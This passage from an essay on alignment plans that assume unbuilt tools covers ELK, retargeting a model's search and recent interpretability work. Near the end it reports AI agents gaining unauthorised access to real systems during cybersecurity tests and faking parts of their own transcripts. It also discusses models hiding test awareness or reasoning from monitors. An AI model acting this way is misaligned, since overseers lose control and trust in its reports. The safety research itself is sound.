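Two of the researchers in Soares's dialogues also answered him. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's approach, agreed that his own ideas did little for the left turn as Soares described it. He thought such a turn was unlikely, so he was working on the situations he expected, mainly by strengthening oversight of both what an AI does and how it reasons. He added that stronger oversight might change the kind of capable system that training produces. Richard Ngo put the chance that Soares was right at perhaps 20 per cent. On those odds, a proposal that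 ignores H but has no other serious faults could still work in the other 80 per cent of cases, though it would be a poor choice as the only plan for a danger that could kill everyone.

The dispute seems hard to settle early. Soares said in advance that he wouldn't be reassured by language models that answer moral questions well, because he expects good answers before the left turn anyway. He might change his mind if people came to understand intelligence better, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a left turn, but he couldn't say which. He admitted that people who doubt him now would probably keep doubting him until it was too late. His view is consistent, but that is also a good reason not to expect others to accept H as he describes it.

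### Which side is being vague?

Premise 3 is a factual claim about what people have explained, and Christiano thought Soares had it backwards. By his account, ARC was writing down particular algorithms for ELK and looking for cases where they would give wrong answers. It also imagined specific ways a model might become more capable, such as by following longer chains of logic or learning by trial and error after release, and asked whether a given alignment method would keep up. It added any gaps it found to a list of problems.

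Christiano wanted Soares to do the same, and to explain what the model is computing if the reporter's accuracy will "fall off a cliff" after the sharp left turn, and why that computation still tracks reality when the reporter doesn't. Christiano had tried to answer this and found no obvious reason for ELK to fail. He called the sharp left turn too vague to use, and said he would very much like to see a better argument for it.

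Wentworth disagreed, arguing that stating the problem precisely may itself be the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on the precise parts will miss it. He thought that once several proposals have run into what feels like the same obstacle, researchers should try to define it and spend little time on proposals that don't address it. He compared Christiano's approach to refusing to form any view about an updated vaccine until a full clinical trial is over.

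Christiano said he would agree if researchers had examined many schemes and found that the left turn made them fail. But the existing schemes failed for simpler reasons that people could already describe, so he didn't think anyone had found the left turn by looking at failures. He gave the example of a sceptic who tells a cryptographer fixing a known way of intercepting messages that the real difficulty is that security is hard. The sceptic may be right, but the cryptographer can't do much with the advice.

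Christiano also summed up the deferral objection as he thought Soares and Yudkowsky applied it to his own work: he was being concrete about the parts that don't matter while pushing all the difficulty into the parts that were still vague. Testing this objection means finding the vague part and checking whether H is in it. In 2022, Christiano had explained how ARC was looking for a solution to ELK, but ARC didn't yet have one. Premise 3 is therefore true of ELK if the standard is a solution, and false if the standard is only a serious attempt at one.

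### Is a proposal that leaves H unsolved still a plan?

Premises 2 and 4 are in tension. If building the tool requires solving H, anyone who seriously tries to build it is working on H, so the research will address H even if the written proposal contains nothing about it.

The researchers who proposed truthful AI made roughly this point. The main author of their paper's appendix on alignment agreed that it had no new way to make AI truthful. He expected truthfulness research to meet many of the same difficulties as alignment, and saw this as a reason to encourage it, since it might attract people who would otherwise never work on alignment. One of his co-authors called using truthful AI to solve alignment more of a "hypothetical sideshow" than a real plan.

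Soares could reply that researchers may spend years on an easier version of the tool and never reach the part that requires H. Someone trying to read an AGI's goals may end up improving a lie detector for chatbots, because that work produces results. So whether premise 4 holds depends on which version of the tool people are trying to build. The premise can also fail when the tool makes H smaller, as a good reduction would.

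Premise 5 depends on what a plan has to contain. Plans can have gaps, so a company could have a plan without a solution to H, as long as it named H as the gap, had people working on it, and had a fallback. It would not have a plan if it left H out and expected good results on current models to be enough. Premise 5 is therefore plausible only if H is untouched, not if it is merely unsolved.

Soares was also judging the whole field more than any single proposal. He was happy for some researchers to try to avoid H, but compared the situation to having many contingency plans and nobody working on the main plan. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent approaches to H, he said, he would start to think the odds were good, even if he doubted each approach. If each had only a 2 per cent chance of success and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would succeed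 would be about 87 per cent. Real approaches share assumptions, so the true figure would be lower. Soares's argument is still a fair reason to want more people working on H, but it doesn't require every proposal to include a solution.

### Impossible, too late, or unexplained

Critics who object that a plan relies on a missing tool may mean that the tool is impossible, that it is unlikely to arrive in time, or that nobody has said how to build it. People often treat these as one objection, although each needs different evidence.

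To show that a goal-reader is impossible, a critic would need an argument about limits, such as a proof that no method can recover a goal from a network's internals. Others could answer by building a working goal-reader or finding a mistake in the proof. Soares doesn't claim that a goal-reader is impossible. He says it is "flatly false" to read him as believing that alignment is extraordinarily hard on a technical level, and he compares alignment to other sciences that people have mastered.

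He does think that success is unlikely in time. He guessed that the theoretical research he liked best would, at the previous decade's pace, take about a century to explain minds well enough to align them. He also thought that people would probably destroy themselves by accident within a few years of building AGI, unless someone used it to end the danger. A critic can object that the work may take too long even when everyone knows how to build the tool. Answering that objection requires showing that the research is going faster than the critic thinks, or that the deadline is further off.

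Soares's other main charge is that hardly anyone was trying to explain how to solve H. He predicted "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard. Readers can check this charge against what researchers have proposed. Researchers can answer it by proposing a specific method, even one that is unlikely to work, which is why he could praise Wentworth's research and still expect it to fail.

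Answering one charge may not answer the others. Christiano's candidate algorithms are a good reply to the charge that nobody has explained how to attempt ELK, but they don't show that ARC will finish before the deadline. Conversely, a critic who finds no method for building a goal-reader has a reason to lower the odds of success, but still has to estimate how likely somebody is to find one in time to use it.

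## When does assuming a tool make the problem smaller?

Computer scientists and mathematicians often solve one problem by assuming a solution to another, and they call this a reduction. Problem A reduces to problem B if anyone who could solve B could then solve A with modest extra work. A proposal that depends on a missing tool is strongest when it is a reduction of this kind.

### What a reduction shows

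Multiplication reduces to squaring, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4. For 12 and 7, the sum is 19 and the difference is 5, so the product is (361 − 25) / 4 = 84. Someone with a machine that squares numbers can therefore multiply using only addition, subtraction and division by 4.

The formula also shows that squaring can't be much easier than multiplication. If it were, people could multiply by squaring, and multiplication would be easy too. More generally, if A takes at least 100 hours whatever the method, and a solution to B would cut that to 10 hours, then solving B takes at least 90.

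If a missing tool would make alignment easy, building the tool is about as hard as alignment, or harder. So the claim that alignment would be easy with a goal-reader is also a reason to expect that a goal-reader will be hard to build. Soares made much the same complaint about tools good enough to solve his hard problem.

But nobody knows how hard alignment is. If a goal-reader turns out to be easy to build, then by the same argument, alignment was easier than people thought.

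A reduction can help even when the new problem is just as hard. Before electronic calculators, some people multiplied large numbers by looking up quarter squares in printed tables. A table of every product of two numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, but a table of quarter squares that does the same job has only about 2,000.

Assuming a missing tool can make the problem smaller in a few ways. The new problem may be better specified, so people can tell when they have solved it. Solutions may be easier to test, since researchers can try out a tool that reads a model's goals on today's models but can't experiment on a superintelligence. Or other people may already be working on the new problem for their own reasons. If none of these is true, the proposer has only renamed the problem.

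### Retargeting a model's search

John Wentworth's proposal to redirect a model's internal search, "Just Retarget the Search", is a good test case because he presented it as a reduction. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argued that if people had the great interpretability tools that other proposals assume, they could use them to align an AI directly and skip the rest of those proposals.

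The search process is the part of a model that takes a goal and works out how to achieve it. It is retargetable if it still works when someone gives it a different goal. The method has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever the developers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the model's general search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it aims at that concept.

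The maze program learned to seek red things instead of doors. A more capable version might have concepts of "red" and "door", and a route-planner that can use either as its destination. The developers would find the "door" concept and the planner, and change the destination from "red" to "door". They wouldn't need to know why training had produced the wrong goal.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same high-level concepts from the same environment. If this is true, the model probably has a concept close to the one the developers have in mind. According to *alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis*, aligning an AI could also take much less data if the hypothesis is true and developers have powerful interpretability tools. The second assumption is that training produces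 a general-purpose, retargetable search.

If both assumptions hold and the tools work, the method removes the inner alignment problem, because the developers write the goal into the model themselves. They still have to choose the goal, which is the outer alignment problem. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's concepts than "human values". He also wanted a target that would leave the AI willing to accept correction even if its goal was slightly wrong. He didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a small error could be fatal.

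Wentworth expected some complications. Developers would probably have to express the target by combining the model's own concepts rather than picking a single one. They would also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned AI from emerging first. He called these details relatively straightforward, but the second doesn't sound straightforward, because the tools would have to recognise a search process that is still taking shape.

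### Has the hard part gone or only moved?

Wentworth called his method a "true reduction" because it eliminates one hard part of alignment and leaves a simpler problem. He contrasted it with the shell game he saw in other proposals. For example, a second AI might check the first, and a third might check the second. Each step sounds reasonable, but the scheme still needs at least one AI that people have some other reason to trust.

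A critic could say that Wentworth has also moved the hard part into the interpretability tools. *The pointer resolution problem* calls building such tools "the hard thing you have to solve" for retargeting to work, but adds that any solution seems bound to face some version of this problem. The argument about reductions implies that the tools must be roughly as hard to build as inner alignment is to solve. So Wentworth's method is an improvement only if the problem of building the tools is better specified, easier to test or already being solved.

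The smaller problem is certainly easier to test. Researchers could train a small maze program, change its destination from "red" to "door", and watch where it goes. They could repeat this hundreds of times at little cost. But success on small programs might not carry over to an AI more capable than the researchers.

The specification is weaker. In the comments, Wentworth and Rohin Shah exchanged several long replies before realizing they were picturing different kinds of search. Experts who disagree about what "find the search process" means would probably also disagree about whether somebody had found it.

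AI companies already fund interpretability for many reasons, but few people work on the first assumption. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, lists retargeting as an aim of that work and estimates that the work has one to ten full-time researchers.

### The model may lack the right concept

The first assumption can fail in a way that is hard to notice. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives the example of trees. A language model learns to predict text written by people, so it is useful for the model to learn which things people would call trees, but not which things actually are trees. The two differ whenever something fools people, such as a realistic plastic tree.

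If developers aimed the search at the first concept, they would get an AI that tries to make things look right to people, which is the problem they already have with training on human approval. Asking for the real concept in plain English wouldn't solve this. It "just passes the buck", because the result then depends on how the model interprets the request.

A concept can also be too vague. *The pointer resolution problem* imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A literal answer wouldn't help much, because the altruist cares about something closer to what we now call moral status. A model's concept of what its developers want could be just as imprecise, since training refines a concept only as far as the training objective requires.

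A model retargeted at a vague concept might behave well at first. But as it learned more, the concept could become more precise in any of several ways, only one of which the developers may have meant. The post suggests making the retargeting part of training, so that the model keeps refining the concept as it learns. The developers would then need to specify the target well themselves, which makes outer alignment more urgent.

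### The model may not have a search that anyone can retarget

Shah thought the second assumption was probably false for the systems that matter. He gave it a low prior because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He also pointed out that search is inefficient. A model can't compare 10^100 plans if it can do only 10^15 calculations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with good plans to compare, and changing the goal of the final comparison might not achieve much.

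Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. The A* algorithm, for example, finds routes by extending whichever partial route has the lowest total of distance so far and estimated distance left. The estimate is a heuristic, or rule of thumb. In a maze, a program can estimate the distance left by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line, and this works for any destination. Wentworth expected capable models to use many heuristics that depend on the environment but not on the goal.

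He also considered people proof that retargetable search exists. His example was a man whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He said that if somebody fixed a person's search on one goal, the person would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite different from a normal human.

Shah asked how this would work in an AI that keeps setting itself new subgoals. Wentworth answered that developers would change only the outermost goal, and the AI would still choose its own subgoals to reach it. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training and to rely less on search.

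Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at ARC, objected that the most efficient systems rely on heuristics specific to one goal. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, combines search with specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. Xu imagined retargeting it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. That goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain more, but the objection also applies to keeping as many pawns as possible until the end. The search would still run, but the rules for spotting winning moves wouldn't help, and somebody would have to recompute the table of solved endgames.

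Xu expected an enormous loss of speed, like that of sorting a list by random shuffling instead of quicksort, an efficient method. With 20 items, random shuffling would take more than two quintillion attempts on average, while quicksort would need about 70 comparisons. An AI with a new goal may not slow down that much, but it might have to relearn many of its heuristics.

Wentworth largely accepted the point about specialised systems, but replied that they "won't be AGIs", and that AGIs pose most of the risk. This is a good reply for Stockfish but less convincing for a general system with uneven skills. Xu noted that humans are general too, yet seem much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and build specialised tools for things they do badly. A retargeted AGI could understand its new goal and still be worse at pursuing it than at pursuing the old one.

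How much this matters depends partly on competition. One commenter thought that developers with such good tools could probably retarget every relevant AI, and that the AIs would then serve human values well enough, though inefficiently. Xu thought even moderate competition would be a problem, because he expected a gap as large as the one between modern neural networks and the older methods they replaced.

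Wentworth's more general defence, in the original post, was that if either assumption is false, many of the complicated schemes probably fail as well. He also argued that if dangerous intelligence turns out to need retargetable search, a system without it may not be very dangerous. The second point would be reassuring if true, but the disagreement with Shah and Xu is largely about whether a system can be dangerous without that kind of search.

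### What a half-finished tool is worth

Shah's other reason for preferring the complicated schemes was that they "degrade gracefully" when the interpretability tools are worse. A proposal degrades gracefully if a tool that does part of the job still provides part of the benefit.

His example was a debate in which the debaters can show only whether particular neurons in each other's networks are active. A debater could still point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens and is probably planning to turn on people. Retargeting can't use such limited evidence, because developers who have found only part of a search process can't safely rewrite its goal. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the main points in choosing between the approaches.

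Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a complete tool by the deadline, a 50 per cent chance of a partial one, and a 30 per cent chance of nothing useful. Proposal X succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the complete tool and never otherwise, so its overall chance of success is 18 per cent. Proposal Y succeeds 60 per cent of the time with the complete tool, 30 per cent of the time with the partial one, and never without either, so its overall chance is 27 per cent. Y is therefore the better proposal, even though X looks better to anyone who assumes that the complete tool exists.

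The result depends on whether the partial tool reduces the risk of catastrophe at all. Shah acknowledged that some people would say it doesn't. Soares, for instance, doubts that modest tools will work on the systems that matter. If the 30 per cent is replaced with zero, Y drops to 12 per cent and X is the better choice.

People can sometimes change a proposal so that the tool has to do less. One commenter suggested that if developers could read a search's target but not change it, they could retrain with different settings until the target came out right. This would be expensive, though they might be able to check the target before each training run finished. But if developers keep retraining until the tool reports a good target, they may end up with a model whose bad target the tool can't detect.

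*Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes an approach that needs even less. Developers would list bad behaviours, such as deceit, and use interpretability to flag when a language model is playing a character who shows one of them. A user could ignore a warning about a supervillain if they had asked for a superhero script, but would discard the text and try again if the same warning appeared when they wanted help planning a UN disarmament conference.

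Each improvement in this detector would help. If it went from catching 90 per cent of deceitful answers to catching 99 per cent, only a tenth as many would get through. But if one missed answer could cause a catastrophe, 99 per cent might still be far too low for a system that produces millions of answers. The proposal also depends on someone watching for the warnings. If that has to be a person, the AI can't do work that must be done faster or more cheaply than a person could do it.

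Any proposal that depends on a tool can be tested the same way, by comparing what it would achieve with today's version of the tool, with one that does half the job, and with the complete one. With a partial tool, for example, Microscope AI could still usefully extract some of what a model knows, but its check for whether the model is pursuing goals may give false comfort if it only sometimes detects them. Developers therefore also need to know which version of the tool they have.

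### Theorems that waited for the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have built on an unproved assumption for much longer than alignment researchers have. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function whose real part lies between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½ (Cook, 2026, *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*). If this is true, the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution.

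Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude and written as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The theorems that had depended on the hypothesis became unconditional without anyone having to change them.

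One example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. It runs a fairly short list of checks on a number, and if a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis is true, any number that isn't prime fails at least one of them. Alpöge's proof covers the version Miller needed, so the test is now reliable without any assumption.

But people didn't wait for the proof to start testing whether numbers were prime. In 1980, Michael Rabin changed the test to choose its checks at random. A number that isn't prime passes each check at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 is less than one in a trillion. In 2002, three Indian computer scientists found a fast test that needed neither randomness nor an unproved assumption. Miller's conditional result was useful even before then, partly because it gave Rabin a test to modify.

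This is encouraging for tool-dependent research, because a good conditional result keeps its value while people wait and may lead to a version that doesn't need the assumption. But the Riemann hypothesis was an exact statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in their library. Nobody could check "great interpretability tools" this way, so two proposals that assume them may be assuming different things.

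Mathematicians have also been more careful about marking what is missing. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft guide to the proof for human readers. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and a few other results, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses. It doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, but it states them in classical terms and lists what remains to be written up, so a reader can pick one and work on it.

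The conditional theorems were also proved, whereas "if we had a goal-reader, alignment would succeed" is usually an informal argument that could be wrong even if someone builds the goal-reader. And a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would hold permanently, while a tool that reads one model's goals may fail on the next model.

The biggest difference is that mathematicians, unlike alignment researchers, had no deadline. They waited 167 years, and the worst consequence was that some theorems stayed conditional.

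### Looking for the case that breaks it

Researchers can also test an informal conditional claim before the tool exists by using Christiano's practice of writing down specific algorithms and looking for cases where they fail. When someone describes such a case, the proposer changes or abandons the algorithm, and the search starts again. The case can be unlikely, as long as nobody has a good reason to rule it out.

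Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Xu used this method in ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's predictions could account for the trick even though a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. The task is to train a reporter that reveals whether the diamond is still there.

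A simple proposal is to train the reporter on cases where people already know the answer. This fails if the reporter learns to predict what a person watching the video would believe. It would get every training case right, but it would report the diamond safe when the video fooled the person. A second proposal is to give people more time and AI assistance so that they can answer harder cases. But some tricks may still be too hard for them to detect, and the reporter could learn to predict what these better-informed people would believe.

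A third proposal is to favour the simplest reporter, in the hope that honest translation is simpler than imitating a person. This fails if the AI's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them takes a more complicated program than modelling a human viewer. By this stage, the vague assumption that the reporter will be honest has become the more specific problem of how to make training favour translation over imitation. Researchers can work on that problem even if they have no solution yet.

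Researchers can use this method with few resources and without building a dangerous AI. But because even an unlikely bad case counts against an algorithm, they may reject algorithms that would have worked on real systems. Failing to find a bad case is also weak evidence that an algorithm works, since researchers may not have thought of the right one.

Wentworth's proposal went through a similar process in the comments, though nobody organised it. In Xu's chess engine example, rewriting the goal leaves the system with the wrong heuristics. In the tree example, the search ends up aimed at what people believe instead of what is true, much like the reporter that imitates a person. To deal with both, the interpretability tools would have to meet two requirements that are not included in "Assume we have great interpretability tools": they would have to distinguish the model's concept of a thing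 from its concept of people's opinions about that thing, and show which heuristics serve only the old goal.

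## Have the expected interpretability tools arrived?

People who assumed "great interpretability tools" around 2022 rarely defined them, but their plans required very reliable ones. A tool that is right most of the time would not be enough to retarget a model's search, confirm that a microscope AI has no goals, or aim an AGI after Soares's "sharp left turn".

Interpretability researchers were just as ambitious. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes a 2021 paper on mechanistic interpretability by Elhage and colleagues, who aimed to reverse engineer a language model's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They thought this might even help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models that nobody had built yet.

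### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power, train it further to fix them, and scan it again to check whether the training had worked.

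His dates didn't fit together well. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035), but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He suggested that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that the United States could use part of it to work on interpretability. Even a two-year delay would move the arrival of such AI from 2027 only to 2029. The 2027 goal therefore makes sense only if it meant something weaker than the full MRI, or if Anthropic was likely to miss it.

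Amodei named a tool and a deadline, but the words "reliably" and "most" don't set a measurable target. He called it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, but did not say what Anthropic would do if the tools were late. He argued that the race was not all-or-nothing, because every advance would help developers diagnose more problems.

### How sparse autoencoders find features

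Much of Amodei's optimism came from a method called the sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers at Anthropic had first tried to interpret single neurons. A few had clear meanings, but most responded to unrelated words and concepts. The researchers explained this with superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

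A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list f, then uses f to rebuild the original as closely as it can. If the rebuilt version is x̂, training tries to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the number of non-zero entries in f).

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second keeps most entries of f at zero, and λ sets its weight. Because only a few entries can be active at a time, each tends to represent something that comes up repeatedly, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers call these entries features and label them by looking at the texts that activate them.

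Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them. Researchers could also use features to change a model's behaviour. When they turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude kept mentioning the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. They could trace some simple reasoning too. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activated "Austin".

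### Google DeepMind's tests

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check whether the features they find are correct. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead tested whether features would help with a practical task. The results, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in 2025, were disappointing.

The task was to detect harmful requests, even when users added a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. The team compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The first was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights fitted to labelled examples. The second used one or a few autoencoder features. The team expected the second to work better on unfamiliar data, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely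 to pick up on accidental patterns in the training set.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A score of 1 means a detector ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A single feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

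One reason is that autoencoders lose information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score was less than 0.001 lower on the training data but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar data.

The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. All the harmful examples were instructions and only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could do well by looking for question marks. The team corrected this for both detectors, which probably made the linear probe look better than it would have otherwise.

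One task can't settle how useful a method is, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged that "harmful intent" may not be a simple concept inside the model. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025), at MIT, found similar results across many kinds of datasets. Features did better only rarely, mainly when many of the labels were wrong. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they described being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong simple method for comparison. Researchers at Anthropic, however, found that features were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

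The DeepMind team stopped treating basic research on autoencoders as a priority. It still considered them useful for some purposes, such as debugging, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability.

The linear probe's success helps tool-dependent proposals less than it seems to, because linear probes are trained on labelled examples. People can label harmful requests by reading them, but nobody has a labelled collection of advanced AIs with hidden misaligned goals, apart from models in which researchers planted the goals themselves. Autoencoders were appealing partly because they find features without labels, so they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

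### A more modest aim

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering neural networks. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for AGI going well, and judge progress by experiment.

Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that stands in for the eventual aim. Researchers should first try the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and design new methods only if these fail. Nanda and colleagues also allow for research driven by curiosity, but advise setting a time limit on it and then testing the findings on a proxy task.

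In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well only during tests. Developers therefore need to know whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, and they can investigate that without fully understanding how the model works.

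This approach quickly shows when a method doesn't help. Researchers put a lot of work into autoencoders before careful comparisons showed how little they added on tasks like these. But a proxy task has to run on today's models, and Soares would say that those are the easy cases. The use of an important discovery can also be hard to foresee. Wentworth's inventor in 1940 would have struggled to name a proxy task that justified studying odd results in his materials. If a strong goal-reader requires such a discovery, pragmatic research might improve weaker tools for years without producing a strong goal-reader.

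### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think the field gave up on complete understanding too soon. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of that evidence in 2019.

Cammarata's best example is InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. Researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons are easy to interpret. If the model had been mixing concepts because it had too few neurons, better design alone shouldn't have made them interpretable.

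He found something similar in language models. In a 2023 OpenAI project that he started, researchers could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons even on their most generous measure. In preliminary work on Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent have one main function and another 7 per cent or so have two related ones. He thinks that many apparently unrelated functions are branches of a single one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

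Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. The blogger testingthewaters praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' models, whose designs are secret. The blogger also noted that a main reason for studying models' internals was that models do unexpected things in new situations. A description based on ordinary text may not cover what a neuron does then.

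In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons without training a detector or labelling any data. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it, and the neurons helped show how.

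This result is better than many people expected from neurons a few years ago, but it is still far from a tool that can read a model's goals. A goal might not correspond to any one neuron, and even if researchers could describe what every neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how huge numbers of them combine to produce an action.

### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic had been one of the main supporters of full understanding. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's interpretability team had also changed its priorities. For years the team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and explain how those components produce behaviour. Over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic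 science, including on how models generalise from their training.

One reason was that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. But much of Lindsey's explanation is about growing demand for tools that work now. Developers currently catch a lot of bad behaviour by reading what models write, including their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

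In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. Lindsey says that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

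Investigators of another incident did not have that information. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts, which were mostly the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully faked small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out better fakes that it had missed. It also couldn't run the main model involved. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the word "interpretability" and did not find it.

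### Translating activations into text

Lindsey finds translating a model's activations into ordinary language the most promising method. Anthropic published one version in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It uses two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn a list of activations into a written description. The second receives only the description and learns to rebuild the activations from it. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activations match the originals.

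The second copy checks the first, because it couldn't rebuild the activations from a description that left out most of what was in them. Nobody has to label any data, and people can read the description directly instead of searching through millions of features.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which nobody could have learned from its written answers alone. They confirmed their main findings by other means. They also gave the method to AI agents trying to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

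But nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being true or even readable. Suppose a description reads, "The user is a nurse who is secretly testing me." If "nurse" is enough to rebuild most of the activations, the rest of the sentence could be made up without lowering the score much. The words could also carry information in a code that the two copies share but people misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, but individual statements in them can still be unreliable. ARC's reporter had the same weakness, since it could score well in training without being honest.

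Older methods are still in use alongside this one. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, say that sparse autoencoders are valuable at Anthropic for studying safety-related behaviour but awkward to use, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations. They tried averaging a model's activations over a whole message before looking for features. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The features found without averaging mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature found with it was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, improved another technique, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing.

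### What the production monitors can do

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. They inspect activations directly, so they could catch a model planning something it doesn't mention in its answer or written reasoning. The team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

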